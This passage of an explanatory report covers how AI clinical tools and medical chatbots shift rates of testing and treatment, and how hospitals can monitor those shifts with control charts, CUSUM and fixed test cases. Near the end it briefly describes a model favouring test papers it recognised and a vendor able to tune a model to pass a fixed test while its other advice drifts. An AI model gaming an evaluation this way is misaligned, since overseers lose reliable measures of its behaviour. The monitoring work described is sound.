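The whole fall in angiography was in procedures that led to no further treatment. Treatment rose slightly even though testing fell, because stents and bypasses became more common. The count of other tests also fell, but it excludes the software analysis. If that analysis counts as a test, patients had more tests than before, though the additional one required no hospital visit.

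Doctors requested the analysis for only about 14% of patients after it became available. If the software caused the entire fall in angiography, it prevented about eight procedures for every 100 patients whose scans it analysed. *Selective FFRCT testing in suspected stable angina in clinical practice* reports that doctors at hospitals using the same kind of analysis decided against angiography for 71% of 375 patients after seeing the result. Some of those patients would not have had an angiography anyway, so the 71% does not measure how much the software changed the rate.

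Doctors in England used their own judgement as well. They ordered angiography for 55% of patients with an abnormal result and 11% of those with a normal one.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because angiography rates in England were already falling before the software arrived, and the pandemic affected the later patients more. Fairbairn and colleagues do not think the pandemic explains the fall in tests, but they say it may explain another result. After adjustment for patient differences, heart attack risk was 18% higher in the later group. A second analysis, which matched similar patients from the two periods, found no significant difference, and death rates were the same.

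### Polyps and repeat colonoscopies

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes polyps. Doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas, the most common polyps that can turn into cancer, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. AI software analyses the video and alerts the doctor when a possible polyp comes into view. The review concludes from randomised trials that the software significantly increases the share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma.

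Doctors decide when a patient needs another colonoscopy partly by what they found in the last one. In *The Impacts of Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Polyps*, Lui, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore expected better detection to shorten the time between colonoscopies. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* includes this as an outcome, comparing how many patients in each group need "intensive surveillance", meaning another colonoscopy within three to five years.

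A rule can produce this shift without making doctors more cautious. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients and asks 100 to return every three years and the other 900 every ten. It performs about 123 repeat colonoscopies a year. If the software finds enough extra polyps to move 30 patients to the shorter schedule, the clinic will eventually perform about 130 a year, or 6% more. The increase will appear only years after the clinic adopts the software, so a comparison of the months before and after would miss it. Doctors may also use the software during the repeat examinations and find still more polyps.

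The size of the shift depends on how many patients are close to the cutoff between schedules. It will be smaller in a clinic where most patients have either no polyps or many than in one where a single extra polyp often shortens the interval.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and hospitals use alerts to help staff recognise it sooner. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes a trial on 45 hospital wards in which software notified the patient's nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team. The patient's nurse and a doctor both had to acknowledge the alert. Alerting so many people might be expected to increase intensive care admissions.

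Studies in emergency departments have not found such an increase. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled nine studies that counted admissions to intensive care. About 25% of patients were admitted there overall. Patients treated with an alert system in place were 0.94 times as likely to be admitted as patients treated without one, with a plausible range from 0.79 to 1.13. If 25% would be admitted without alerts, this range means that about 20% to 28% would be admitted with them, so the studies cannot rule out a modest increase.

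Studies that count only patients diagnosed with sepsis can also mislead, because an alert can change who is diagnosed. Suppose doctors diagnose 100 patients and send 25 to intensive care. With an alert, they also recognise 15 milder cases and send one of them to intensive care. The rate falls from 25% to about 23%, although one more person has gone to intensive care. The share of patients who die would fall in the same way, even if the alert prevented no deaths. The pooled studies found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. Some of that could come from diagnosing more mild cases, and some could be real, since earlier treatment may prevent deaths without changing intensive-care admissions.

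### Why some tools raise rates and others lower them

The effect depends largely on which decisions the advice can change. Software can only increase intervention if it checks cases that clinicians were going to leave alone, and can only reduce it if it checks cases in which they were going to act. The early mammography software looked for things radiologists had overlooked, whereas doctors in England used the blood-flow software for patients whose scans already showed a possibly serious narrowing.

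de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tried one program in both positions on the mammograms of 10,889 women in Scotland. First, it checked examinations that radiologists had cleared. It flagged 1,345 of them, and after another look radiologists recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. This raised the recall rate by 11.3%.

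The researchers then simulated a different use, in which the software replaced the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first that a woman needed no recall. This gave the second radiologist fewer chances to object, and the recall rate fell by 12.2%, while every cancer that routine screening had found was still detected. Using the software in both ways left the recall rate almost unchanged and raised cancer detection by 10.4%. A simulation cannot show whether radiologists would behave differently if they knew that nobody else would check their work.

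The software's cut-off can affect the recall rate as much as its position in the workflow. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) lists the results of a Danish simulation that replaced one of two radiologists with software. The recall rate was 2.70% with two radiologists, 3.36% with the software at one cut-off, and 2.71% at a stricter cut-off.

An AI tool's cut-off may need adjusting when the tool is used on a different set of images. When Google's mammography software ran at 12 British sites, the images differed enough from earlier ones that the cut-off needed resetting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Before a study in Scotland, the vendor recommended such an adjustment, but the researchers did not have time to make it. Without it, the software recommended recall for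 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site.

Recall rates also depend on who settles disagreements between the software and a radiologist. In a German simulation that Sossavi and colleagues include, a woman was recalled if either the radiologist or the software flagged her examination. Up to 25.5% of women would have been recalled, compared with 13.4% under the usual reading by two radiologists. In Scotland, radiologists made the final decision on the flagged examinations and rejected 96% of the flags.

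These differences do not explain every result. Sossavi and colleagues found that recalls fell by 11% on average when software sorted examinations by risk before radiologists read them, but in Spain recalls rose by 14.8% when examinations were sorted this way. Perhaps radiologists who know that the software has removed the easy cases examine the rest more closely, as the insurance reviewers did in the earlier example.

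The Spanish rise in recalls, about 15%, does not seem to reflect poor accuracy. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that a recalled woman was as likely to have cancer as before.

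## Do large language models lean towards more or less intervention?

On medical questions, most of the large language models that researchers have tested lean towards more intervention. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Mammography software gives a score, and someone chooses a cut-off that a hospital can look up and change. A language model writes "see a doctor today" or "rest at home", and no setting shows how high a patient's risk must be for it to recommend a doctor instead of rest.

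Researchers have to measure a model's lean, meaning how much more or less often it recommends an intervention than professionals would in the same cases.

### Admission, imaging and antibiotics

One of the clearest measurements, though already old, comes from *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024). The study gave two OpenAI models the doctor's notes on history and physical examination from 1,000 emergency department visits, a sample that reflected the usual mix of patients. The models had to say whether each patient should be admitted, needed imaging such as an X-ray, or needed antibiotics. A resident physician (a qualified doctor still in specialist training) answered the same questions from the same notes. The rates below are calculated from the study's counts.

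| Share of patients | Admission | Imaging | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital actually did | 23.8% | 63.0% | 17.2% |
| Resident physician | 23.0% | 63.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.1% | 93.3% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4 | 80.5% | 75.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4, told to recommend only what is "absolutely required" | 68.0% | 63.1% | 18.7% |

GPT-4 recommended admitting four patients in five, when the hospital had admitted fewer than one in four. But it recommended antibiotics at a rate slightly closer to the hospital's than the resident did. How far a model leans towards or away from intervention can therefore vary widely between decisions.

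The hospital's decisions were not necessarily right, and its doctors could see test results that the models lacked. But missing information doesn't explain the models' high admission rates well, because the resident worked from the same notes as the models and came within a percentage point of the hospital's rate.

The extra instruction brought GPT-4's imaging rate almost exactly into line with the hospital's. But the model recommended imaging for 128 patients who had not had any and advised against it for 127 who had. It disagreed with the hospital on a quarter of the patients, so a model can often be wrong even if it doesn't lean towards more or less imaging.

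Both models are now obsolete. *A Practical Guide to the Utilization of ChatGPT in the Emergency Department*, a review, describes the same tendency towards caution in other early studies of triage. In two small pilot studies, however, ChatGPT's imaging recommendations matched professional guidelines in 40 of 40 cases and 85 of 94 cases, respectively.

### Chatbots that advise patients

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public directly. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 descriptions of patients, varying details such as race, sex and whether a relative had played down the symptoms, which gave 960 answers. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

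When the patient could safely have stayed at home, 64.8% of the answers recommended more urgent care, usually a scheduled visit to a doctor. When the patient needed the emergency department, 51.6% of the answers recommended less urgent care. The second figure attracted more attention, but it is based on only four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes. The chatbot never recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in a further test with strokes and other textbook emergencies.

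A tool that errs towards the middle in this way would probably increase visits to doctors, since minor complaints are far more common than emergencies. Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice, and 600 of them could stay at home while 10 need emergency care. At the study's error rates, about 389 would get advice to seek care they didn't need, and about 5 would get advice to wait when they shouldn't.

Half of the descriptions were borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both reasonable. In these cases, 96% of the answers were acceptable, but 60.8% were the less urgent option. That share was 72.7% when the choice was between the emergency department and a doctor within 48 hours. A reviewer who checked these answers one at a time would have approved nearly all of them. The study gives no figure for how often doctors would have chosen the less urgent option, so these percentages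 show a lean only by comparison with an even split.

The form of the question can change the result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave basic versions of the same 60 descriptions to six other models. On the four emergencies, the models' answers were not urgent enough 17% of the time in the original multiple-choice format and 50% of the time when they answered freely. Each free answer scored as not urgent enough told the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring counted as "24 to 48 hours". The format had the opposite effect in a separate test on an asthma case, where GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 multiple-choice answers and in all 25 free ones. A lean measured with multiple-choice questions may therefore differ from the one users encounter.

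In the broadest comparison, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots from eight companies on 112 cases. All 15 tended to overrate urgency. Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, or about 61% of all answers about patients who were not emergencies. The chatbots underrated 5.5% of the emergencies. An AI model wrote the cases, and pairs of clinicians who rated them agreed on the right level only 63% of the time. But the errors followed a similar pattern when the researchers used the clinicians' ratings as the standard.

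These tests measure recommendation rates, but people may not follow the recommendations. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of triage software generally, cites a study in which 60% of users who got overly urgent advice intended to follow it. In another study, 53% of patients whom the software rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people who asked AI about symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search.

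### Different advice for different patients

A model's average tendency towards more or less intervention can hide large differences between patient groups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who took 1,000 emergency department cases and wrote 32 versions of each, changing only the patient's social description. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million answers. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as for other patients. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients described as high-income.

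Suppose a model recommends a mental health assessment for 12% of patients in a group that makes up 5% of all patients, and for 2% of everyone else. The overall rate would be 2.5%, and a hospital that monitored only that figure might not notice the difference between the groups. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no clear effect of race or sex in ChatGPT Health, but their data could not rule out a substantial one.

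### What health workers did with the advice

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covers 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers planned each patient's care, read a language model's comments on the plan, and could then revise it. A physician then saw every patient and decided on the actual treatment, so the study could measure only the tests that the workers planned.

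| Patients with a planned test | Before the advice | After the advice | Physician's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% |
| Urinary tract infection | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Anaemia | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% |

The advice lowered one rate slightly and raised the other two by more than half, even though the researchers had written the model's instructions to discourage excessive testing. Few of the extra tests were positive. For anaemia, one of 27 was positive (3.7%), compared with 11% when the researchers tested patients with symptoms more broadly. For urinary infection, one of 15 was positive (6.7%), compared with 4% from broad testing, but 15 tests are too few for that difference to mean much.

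The workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that would have brought their plans closer to the physician's, so letting them reject recommendations did little to filter out the unhelpful ones.

The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in the revised plans, but academic doctors who read 59 of the cases on paper clearly preferred them. The academics may have known more about long-term risks such as high blood pressure, or they may have missed things that were obvious in person. Either way, a clinic that relied on file reviews would have received mostly favorable assessments of advice that raised two of its testing rates.

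Results from Kenya are more reassuring. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. These error counts don't show whether those clinicians prescribed more or less.

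*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later trial at Penda, did measure prescribing. The trial randomly gave the tool to about half of 103 clinicians, who saw 9,691 patients. The tool did not change how often patients with fever got antibiotics, but spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, from $3.85. Diagnoses of high blood pressure did not clearly change. The odds of a new diagnosis could have been anywhere from 33% lower to 8% higher with the tool. Clinicians with the tool classed slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes, possibly because it had helped them see that some already had the disease.

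Given the trial's results, the tool probably did not cause a large shift in antibiotic prescribing for fever at Penda, though this subgroup was small. The results are weaker evidence about other clinics, because Penda already audited its clinicians regularly and had spent months adapting the tool to local guidelines.

### A preference for inaction in moral dilemmas

In moral dilemmas, however, models often lean towards inaction. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one version of a dilemma about a badly injured deer, a friend will put the deer down only if you ask him to. In the other, he will do it unless you stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die would answer yes to asking him and no to stopping him. A model that answers no both times favours inaction whatever happens to the deer, a pattern psychologists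 call omission bias.

The share of dilemmas in which a model answered no both times ranged from 6.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model. Seven of the eight models showed this omission bias more often than the reverse. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which answered yes both times in 22.7% of the dilemmas. Within each model family, the larger model had less omission bias. All eight models are now well behind the best, so these figures may not hold for current chatbots.

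The researchers deliberately chose dilemmas on which ethical theories disagree. Omission bias averaged about 30% on these dilemmas and about 12% on a sample of those they left out. If medical advice follows the same pattern, the bias would be strongest in borderline cases, where it could change how often patients are tested or treated without causing clear errors.

Omission bias favours whatever will happen if nobody acts, which is sometimes an intervention. A model with this bias might advise a patient to go ahead with an operation that is already scheduled, but advise against scheduling the same operation. In a hospital that treats by default, the bias would help keep the treatment rate high.

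Caution may explain both the advice to see a doctor in the medical tests and the advice to leave things alone in the moral tests, since both kinds of advice are hard to criticise afterwards. This is speculation, because the two sets of tests used different questions and mostly different models.

### Where a lean comes from

A model first learns from existing text, so it can pick up the writers' habits. Agweyu and colleagues warn that most of the medical text models learn from comes from richer countries, where common diseases and available tests differ from those in Kenya. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health may have learned from too few very mild and very severe cases, which would explain why its answers cluster in the middle.

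Companies then train the model further by rewarding answers that human raters or other software score highly. If the raters penalize a missed emergency more than a needless visit, the model will learn to recommend more visits. Many separate ratings therefore settle the earlier trade-off between *M* and *F*, and nobody has to write down a threshold.

Rewarding a model for pleasing users could also raise intervention rates. In Korom and colleagues' study, 7.9% of patients who got inappropriate medication later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate medication. Patients seem to have been more satisfied when they left with more drugs. Training a medical chatbot on patient satisfaction might therefore teach it to recommend unnecessary treatment.

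Company policy can also push a model towards more or less intervention. ChatGPT Health shows a banner with a crisis line in some conversations about suicide. When researchers described a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared all 16 times. When they added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on his risk, it never appeared. OpenAI is unlikely to have intended this.

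The organisation that installs a model can make it lean towards more or less intervention through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. At Penda, the model at first gave too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories, so staff rewrote the prompt to be more lenient. They also added examples so that missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure, would trigger a red alert. In effect, the prompt's wording set the threshold for an alert. An organisation could use the same method to build in a lean that serves its own interests.

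Outsiders usually see only the finished product, so they can measure a lean without being able to tell which of these causes produced it.

### What changes with a new version

A new model can give substantially different advice on identical cases. In the table of emergency department recommendations, switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the same question and notes lowered the recommendation rate by 58 percentage points for antibiotics and about 15 for admission. If doctors had followed the advice in just one case in ten, the switch would have lowered the rate of antibiotic treatment by almost 6 points.

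Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer chatbots on the same psychiatric cases. Accuracy rose by 25 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 6.8 points from Grok-3 to Grok-4. It fell by 5.4 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 2.7 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In nearly all errors, the chatbot recommended care that was too urgent, so the newer Gemini almost certainly recommended urgent care much less often than the older one. The smaller changes could be noise, partly because the wording of patients' messages varied between trials.

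Penda designed AI Consult to make it easy to replace one model with another. This lets the clinics benefit quickly from better models, but the advice to every clinician could also change on the same day, even if the prompt and the screen stay the same.

### One adviser for 400 hospitals

The leans of individual doctors partly cancel out across a health system, and so would those of many independent AI advisers.

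Suppose 400 hospitals each handle 10,000 cases a year and each uses a different AI adviser. The advisers' leans are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so about two-thirds are within 4 points of zero. The standard deviation of the average lean across all the hospitals is 4/√400, or 0.2 points. If all 400 use the same model, their leans don't cancel out and the standard deviation stays at 4 points. Assuming that people follow the advice, a lean of one standard deviation would raise or lower the number of interventions by 160,000 a year with a shared model, compared with 8,000 with separate ones.

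The lean of any one hospital's adviser has a standard deviation of 4 points in both cases, so the hospital's risk is the same. Its managers therefore have little reason to worry about which advisers the other 399 hospitals use.

Models from different companies are unlikely to be fully independent, because they learn from much of the same text and are trained in similar ways. If the leans of any two advisers have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the average lean across 400 advisers is 4 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/400) points. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 gives about 1.3 points, more than six times the 0.2 points for independent advisers.

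Buying models from several companies also does not correct a lean that all the models share. All 15 chatbots in the psychiatric study were too quick to recommend urgent care, so hospitals choosing among them would still, on average, get advice that was too urgent. The nine models in Omar and colleagues' experiment also shared the same social patterns.

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many institutions rely on the same algorithm. Hiring is a common example. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually try another, but this won't help if every employer uses the same software. Patients could lose the benefit of a second opinion in the same way.

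On the other hand, a shared lean is easier to find and correct. If every hospital uses the same adviser, one test on a fixed set of cases covers them all, and so does one correction. One added instruction lowered GPT-4's imaging rate by 12 points. Checking 400 different advisers would take 400 tests, and many hospitals would probably never run theirs. A shared adviser that has been tested and corrected could well leave the overall rate closer to where it should be than 400 unchecked ones would.

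This depends on whether the people who can change the model have a reason to look for the lean, and on whether they correct it properly, since a mistake would also reach every hospital at once. The hospitals may struggle to notice a problem, because if all 400 adopt the adviser on the same day, none can compare itself with a neighbour that doesn't use it.

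## How can a shift in the rate be noticed?

A hospital can notice a shift by comparing the share of all eligible cases that receive an intervention with the share it recorded before the tool arrived. Anyone with access to the tool can also run the same test cases on each new version to see whether the advice has changed. Yet only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

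### What to count and record

The denominator should include every case in which someone could have taken the action, whether or not the tool flagged it. Suppose software flags 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients. Doctors treat 800 of the flagged patients and 2,200 of the other 9,000, or 30% overall. The vendor then lowers the cut-off, and the software flags another 1,000 patients. Doctors used to treat 300 patients like these and now treat 600, so the overall rate rises to 33%. But the treated share falls in both groups, from 80% to 70% of flagged patients and from 24.4% to 23.8% of unflagged patients. A hospital that tracked only those two shares would think its doctors were treating fewer patients.

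One way to get a proper baseline is to run the software silently before launch. *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior* describes software that checked drug orders against patients' laboratory results. The software processed 7,017 orders silently before launch and 9,274 afterwards, when it showed an alert for 11.8% of them. Doctors abandoned 8.3% of the orders that triggered an alert, compared with 5.4% of the earlier orders that would have triggered one. This difference could be due to chance.

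A baseline is less useful if the tool, or a similar one, has already affected it. Doctors may have been consulting a chatbot on their own phones before the hospital bought one, and Kentucky's court officers could tell judges the risk level before the 2011 law required it. Comparing later rates with such a baseline shows only the additional effect of the official launch.

For each case, the log should contain the recommendation, the decision and the version of the tool. Recording clicks alone is not enough, because a click may not match the decision. In the hospital system described in *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool*, one of the four ways doctors could answer a warning about a risky drug was to "accept" it without doing anything. The researchers rightly counted that as ignoring the warning.

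A product can change while its name stays the same. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI programs that grade other AI programs, and advise hospitals to record the full prompt and settings as well as the model version.

Hospitals also have to keep the log. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring system for chest X-ray software at two English and Scottish hospital groups. The system kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted one site's data too late to analyse how the software had behaved there.

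### Adjusting for case mix

A raw rate can stay flat while decisions change. In this example, the hospital sees fewer severe cases after launch than before:

| Kind of case | Cases before | Rate before | Cases after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 600 | 10% | 700 | 15% |
| Severe | 400 | 60% | 300 | 65% |
| All | 1,000 | 30% | 1,000 | 30% |

Doctors intervene more often in both kinds of case, but the overall rate is still 30% because more of the patients now have mild illness. To remove the effect of case mix, the hospital can calculate how many interventions the new patients would have had at the old rates. The expected number is 700 × 0.10 + 300 × 0.60 = 250. The observed number is 300, so doctors are intervening 20% more often than before in similar patients.

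With more than two kinds of patient, analysts usually fit a statistical model to the baseline cases and use it to estimate each new patient's probability of intervention. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of interventions. Luis and colleagues used this method to adjust the software's findings for age and sex, but acknowledge that other differences between patients may remain.

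Adjusting for something the tool has changed can hide the shift. Suppose the software in the example also prompts doctors to record more symptoms, so they now class 100 of the 700 mild cases as severe. The expected number becomes 600 × 0.10 + 400 × 0.60 = 300, which equals the observed number, and the 20% increase disappears. Analysts should adjust only for facts that the tool could not have influenced, such as age.

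Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out. If two groups of equal size start at 30%, and one rises to 36% while the other falls to 24%, the overall rate stays at 30%. Monitoring each group separately would reveal both shifts. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tracked newborns in poor condition separately for first-time mothers and for women who had given birth before. But each group has fewer cases, and more charts mean more false alarms. If 20 independent charts each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Luis and colleagues ran many charts without correcting for this, and warn that some of their alarms may be due to chance.

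### How many cases it takes

Two design choices determine how many cases a before-and-after comparison needs. The significance level is the chance of declaring a shift when there is none, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real shift of a given size, usually 80%. For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases needed on each side is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

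The factor 7.85 comes from those two choices. Detecting a move from 30% to 33% takes about 3,760 cases before the launch and as many after it. Detecting a move from 30% to 31% takes about 33,270 in each period, because a difference one-third as large needs about nine times as many cases.

A hospital with 300 eligible cases a month would need more than a year of data on each side of the change to detect the larger shift, and more than nine years on each side to detect the smaller. A vendor serving 400 such hospitals would have about 4,000 cases a day, enough to detect the larger shift after one day and the smaller after nine. It should still wait a few weeks in either case, because patients who arrive at weekends may differ from those who arrive on weekdays.

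The party best placed to see a shift is therefore often the one that others need to oversee, as in the Practice Fusion case. But many vendors know only what their software recommended, not what the doctor then did. The hospital has that information but too few cases to detect a shift. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track changes in the software and hospitals track its effects on care, and warns that separate data stores may make this difficult. One solution is for hospitals to share only totals. In the system that Luis and colleagues tested, each hospital analysed its own X-rays and sent summary results to a central dashboard, so patients' images never left the site.

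### Control charts

Hospitals can also monitor a rate continuously, using methods developed in factories to detect production faults. These methods are meant to distinguish a real change in a process from its ordinary variation (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*).

A control chart plots the rate for each month and raises an alarm if it falls outside set limits. With a baseline rate *p*₀ and *n* cases a month, the usual limits are

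*p*₀ ± 3√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

For a baseline of 30% and 300 cases a month, the limits are 22.1% and 37.9%. If the true rate rises to 33%, most monthly rates will fall within them, and the hospital will wait more than two years on average for an alarm. With 120,000 cases a month, the vendor's limits would be 29.6% and 30.4%, and the same rise would almost certainly trigger an alarm in the first month.

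A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is better at detecting small, lasting shifts because it adds up the evidence from successive cases. The simplest version plots the running total of observed minus expected interventions. This total fluctuates around zero while the rate stays at the old 30%, but climbs by about three for every 100 cases if the rate rises to 33%.

Sibanda and Sibanda combined this chart with a second kind that has a formal alarm level. The analyst first chooses a rate *p*₁ that would be worth detecting. After each case *t*, the new total is

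*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ)

where *W*ₜ is ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if the doctor intervened and ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) if not. With *p*₀ = 0.30 and *p*₁ = 0.33, each intervention adds about 0.095 and each decision not to intervene subtracts about 0.044. At the old rate these changes slightly more than cancel out, and the total keeps falling back to zero. At 33% it tends to rise by about 0.2 for every 100 cases. The total can't go below zero, so a long period with few interventions doesn't delay a later alarm.

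If the alarm level is 4.3, a hospital with 300 cases a month can expect a false alarm about once in ten years. It would detect a move to 33% after about 1,600 cases on average, or between five and six months. A monthly control chart with limits set to give the same false-alarm rate would take about nine months.

The CUSUM seems to do better than the earlier sample-size calculation only because it treats the baseline rate as exactly known. A long baseline matters as much as a sensitive chart, because after a year of recording, this hospital would know its old rate only to within about 1.5 percentage points. If the true rate had been 31.5% all along, a chart set to 30% would raise a false alarm after about 15 months on average instead of ten years.

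Many existing charts could not detect a shift this small. Luis and colleagues designed theirs to detect a doubling of the odds that the software reports a finding, which would be a rise from 30% to 46%. With that setting, the chart's total tends to rise only if the rate exceeds about 38%, so a rate of 33% would probably not trigger an alarm. The setting is reasonable for catching a broken tool and limits false alarms, but the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the rate hasn't moved.

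Slow drift is hard to detect if the hospital updates its baseline every year. Suppose the rate rises by one percentage point a year for three years. With 3,600 cases a year, each annual comparison has only about a 15% chance of detecting the change. Keeping the original baseline solves that problem, but after several years new treatments or guidelines could also explain the difference.

The rate of intervention can change even when the tool's advice doesn't. At one of the two sites that Luis and colleagues studied, X-ray readers agreed with the software about 70% of the time at first and, according to the fitted trend, about 82% by the tenth session. They may have become too trusting or learned that the software was usually right. There were only four readers, and no individual's change was large enough to trigger an alarm. Still, a hospital that charted only the software's output would have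 missed the trend. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, a study of AI in radiotherapy, suggests tracking each user separately, since a department's average can hide a change in one person's reliance.

### Funnel plots

A funnel plot compares many hospitals at once, with each hospital's rate on the vertical axis and its number of cases on the horizontal axis. Two curved limits around the target, often the average rate, form a funnel that narrows as the number of cases grows. *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots* explains that analysts often draw one pair of limits that 5% of ordinary providers would cross by chance and a wider pair that 0.2% would cross. *Closing the gap in implementation of HIV clinical guidelines* used funnel plots to compare how many patients at different clinics had missed prompt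 treatment or a recommended blood test.

With a target of 30% and 3,600 cases a year, the wider limits are 27.6% and 32.4%, so a hospital at 33% would probably stand out. But this assumes that all hospitals would have the same rate if not for chance. In practice their rates differ for many reasons, so limits that allow only for chance would flag too many hospitals. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* describes a common remedy, which is to widen the limits to allow for ordinary differences between hospitals. If those differences have a standard deviation of three percentage points, the limits of 27.6% and 32.4% become 20.4% and 39.6%, and a hospital at 33% would no longer stand out.

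A rate within a funnel plot's limits doesn't rule out a real difference between hospitals. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, found that units within the limits may still differ systematically in their death rates. A funnel plot also can't show a shift that affects every hospital equally. If all of them adopt the same adviser and their rates rise from 30% to 33%, the average rises too, and the plot looks much as it did before.

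### The same cases on every version

An auditor can test a tool's advice without waiting for patients by running every version on the same set of cases and counting how often each version recommends the intervention. The auditor should deliberately choose mostly borderline cases, because a random sample would contain mostly clear ones, as in the earlier example of 100,000 cases.

Using the same cases each time also removes the differences between patients that make before-and-after comparisons so slow. Suppose a new version changes its advice on 38 of 200 borderline cases, 34 towards intervention and 4 away from it. If the changes were random, about 19 would go each way, and a split of 34 to 4 would be extremely unlikely. The recommendation rate has risen by 15 points among these cases, which is three points overall if a fifth of all real cases are borderline. Detecting a change of that size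 in decisions would take thousands of patients. Testing 200 well-chosen cases can reveal it in the advice, but can't show how far people will follow that advice.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) is an audit of this kind in scientific publishing rather than medicine. Guo had twenty AI models review machine-learning conference submissions before the conference made its decisions. On the same 183 papers, the share that Anthropic's Claude Opus placed on the "accept" side fell by 52 percentage points between version 4.6, released in February 2026, and version 5.5, released in September. Rerunning either version on about two dozen papers changed only one verdict, so random variation does not explain the fall.

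The two versions ranked 57 papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but the newer version's acceptance rate was 44 percentage points lower. A check of ranking accuracy alone would have missed most of that change. When Guo told both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers, the older one accepted 92% and the newer one 12%. The actual rate therefore still has to be measured, even when the prompt states the desired one.

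A fixed set of test cases loses its value if the tool has already been exposed to them. Guo found that Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 previously decided papers that it labelled as recognised, when about five acceptances would have been expected. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that a secret set stops being an independent test once developers use its results to guide revisions. A vendor could then return the rate on the test cases to normal while the advice on other cases kept shifting.

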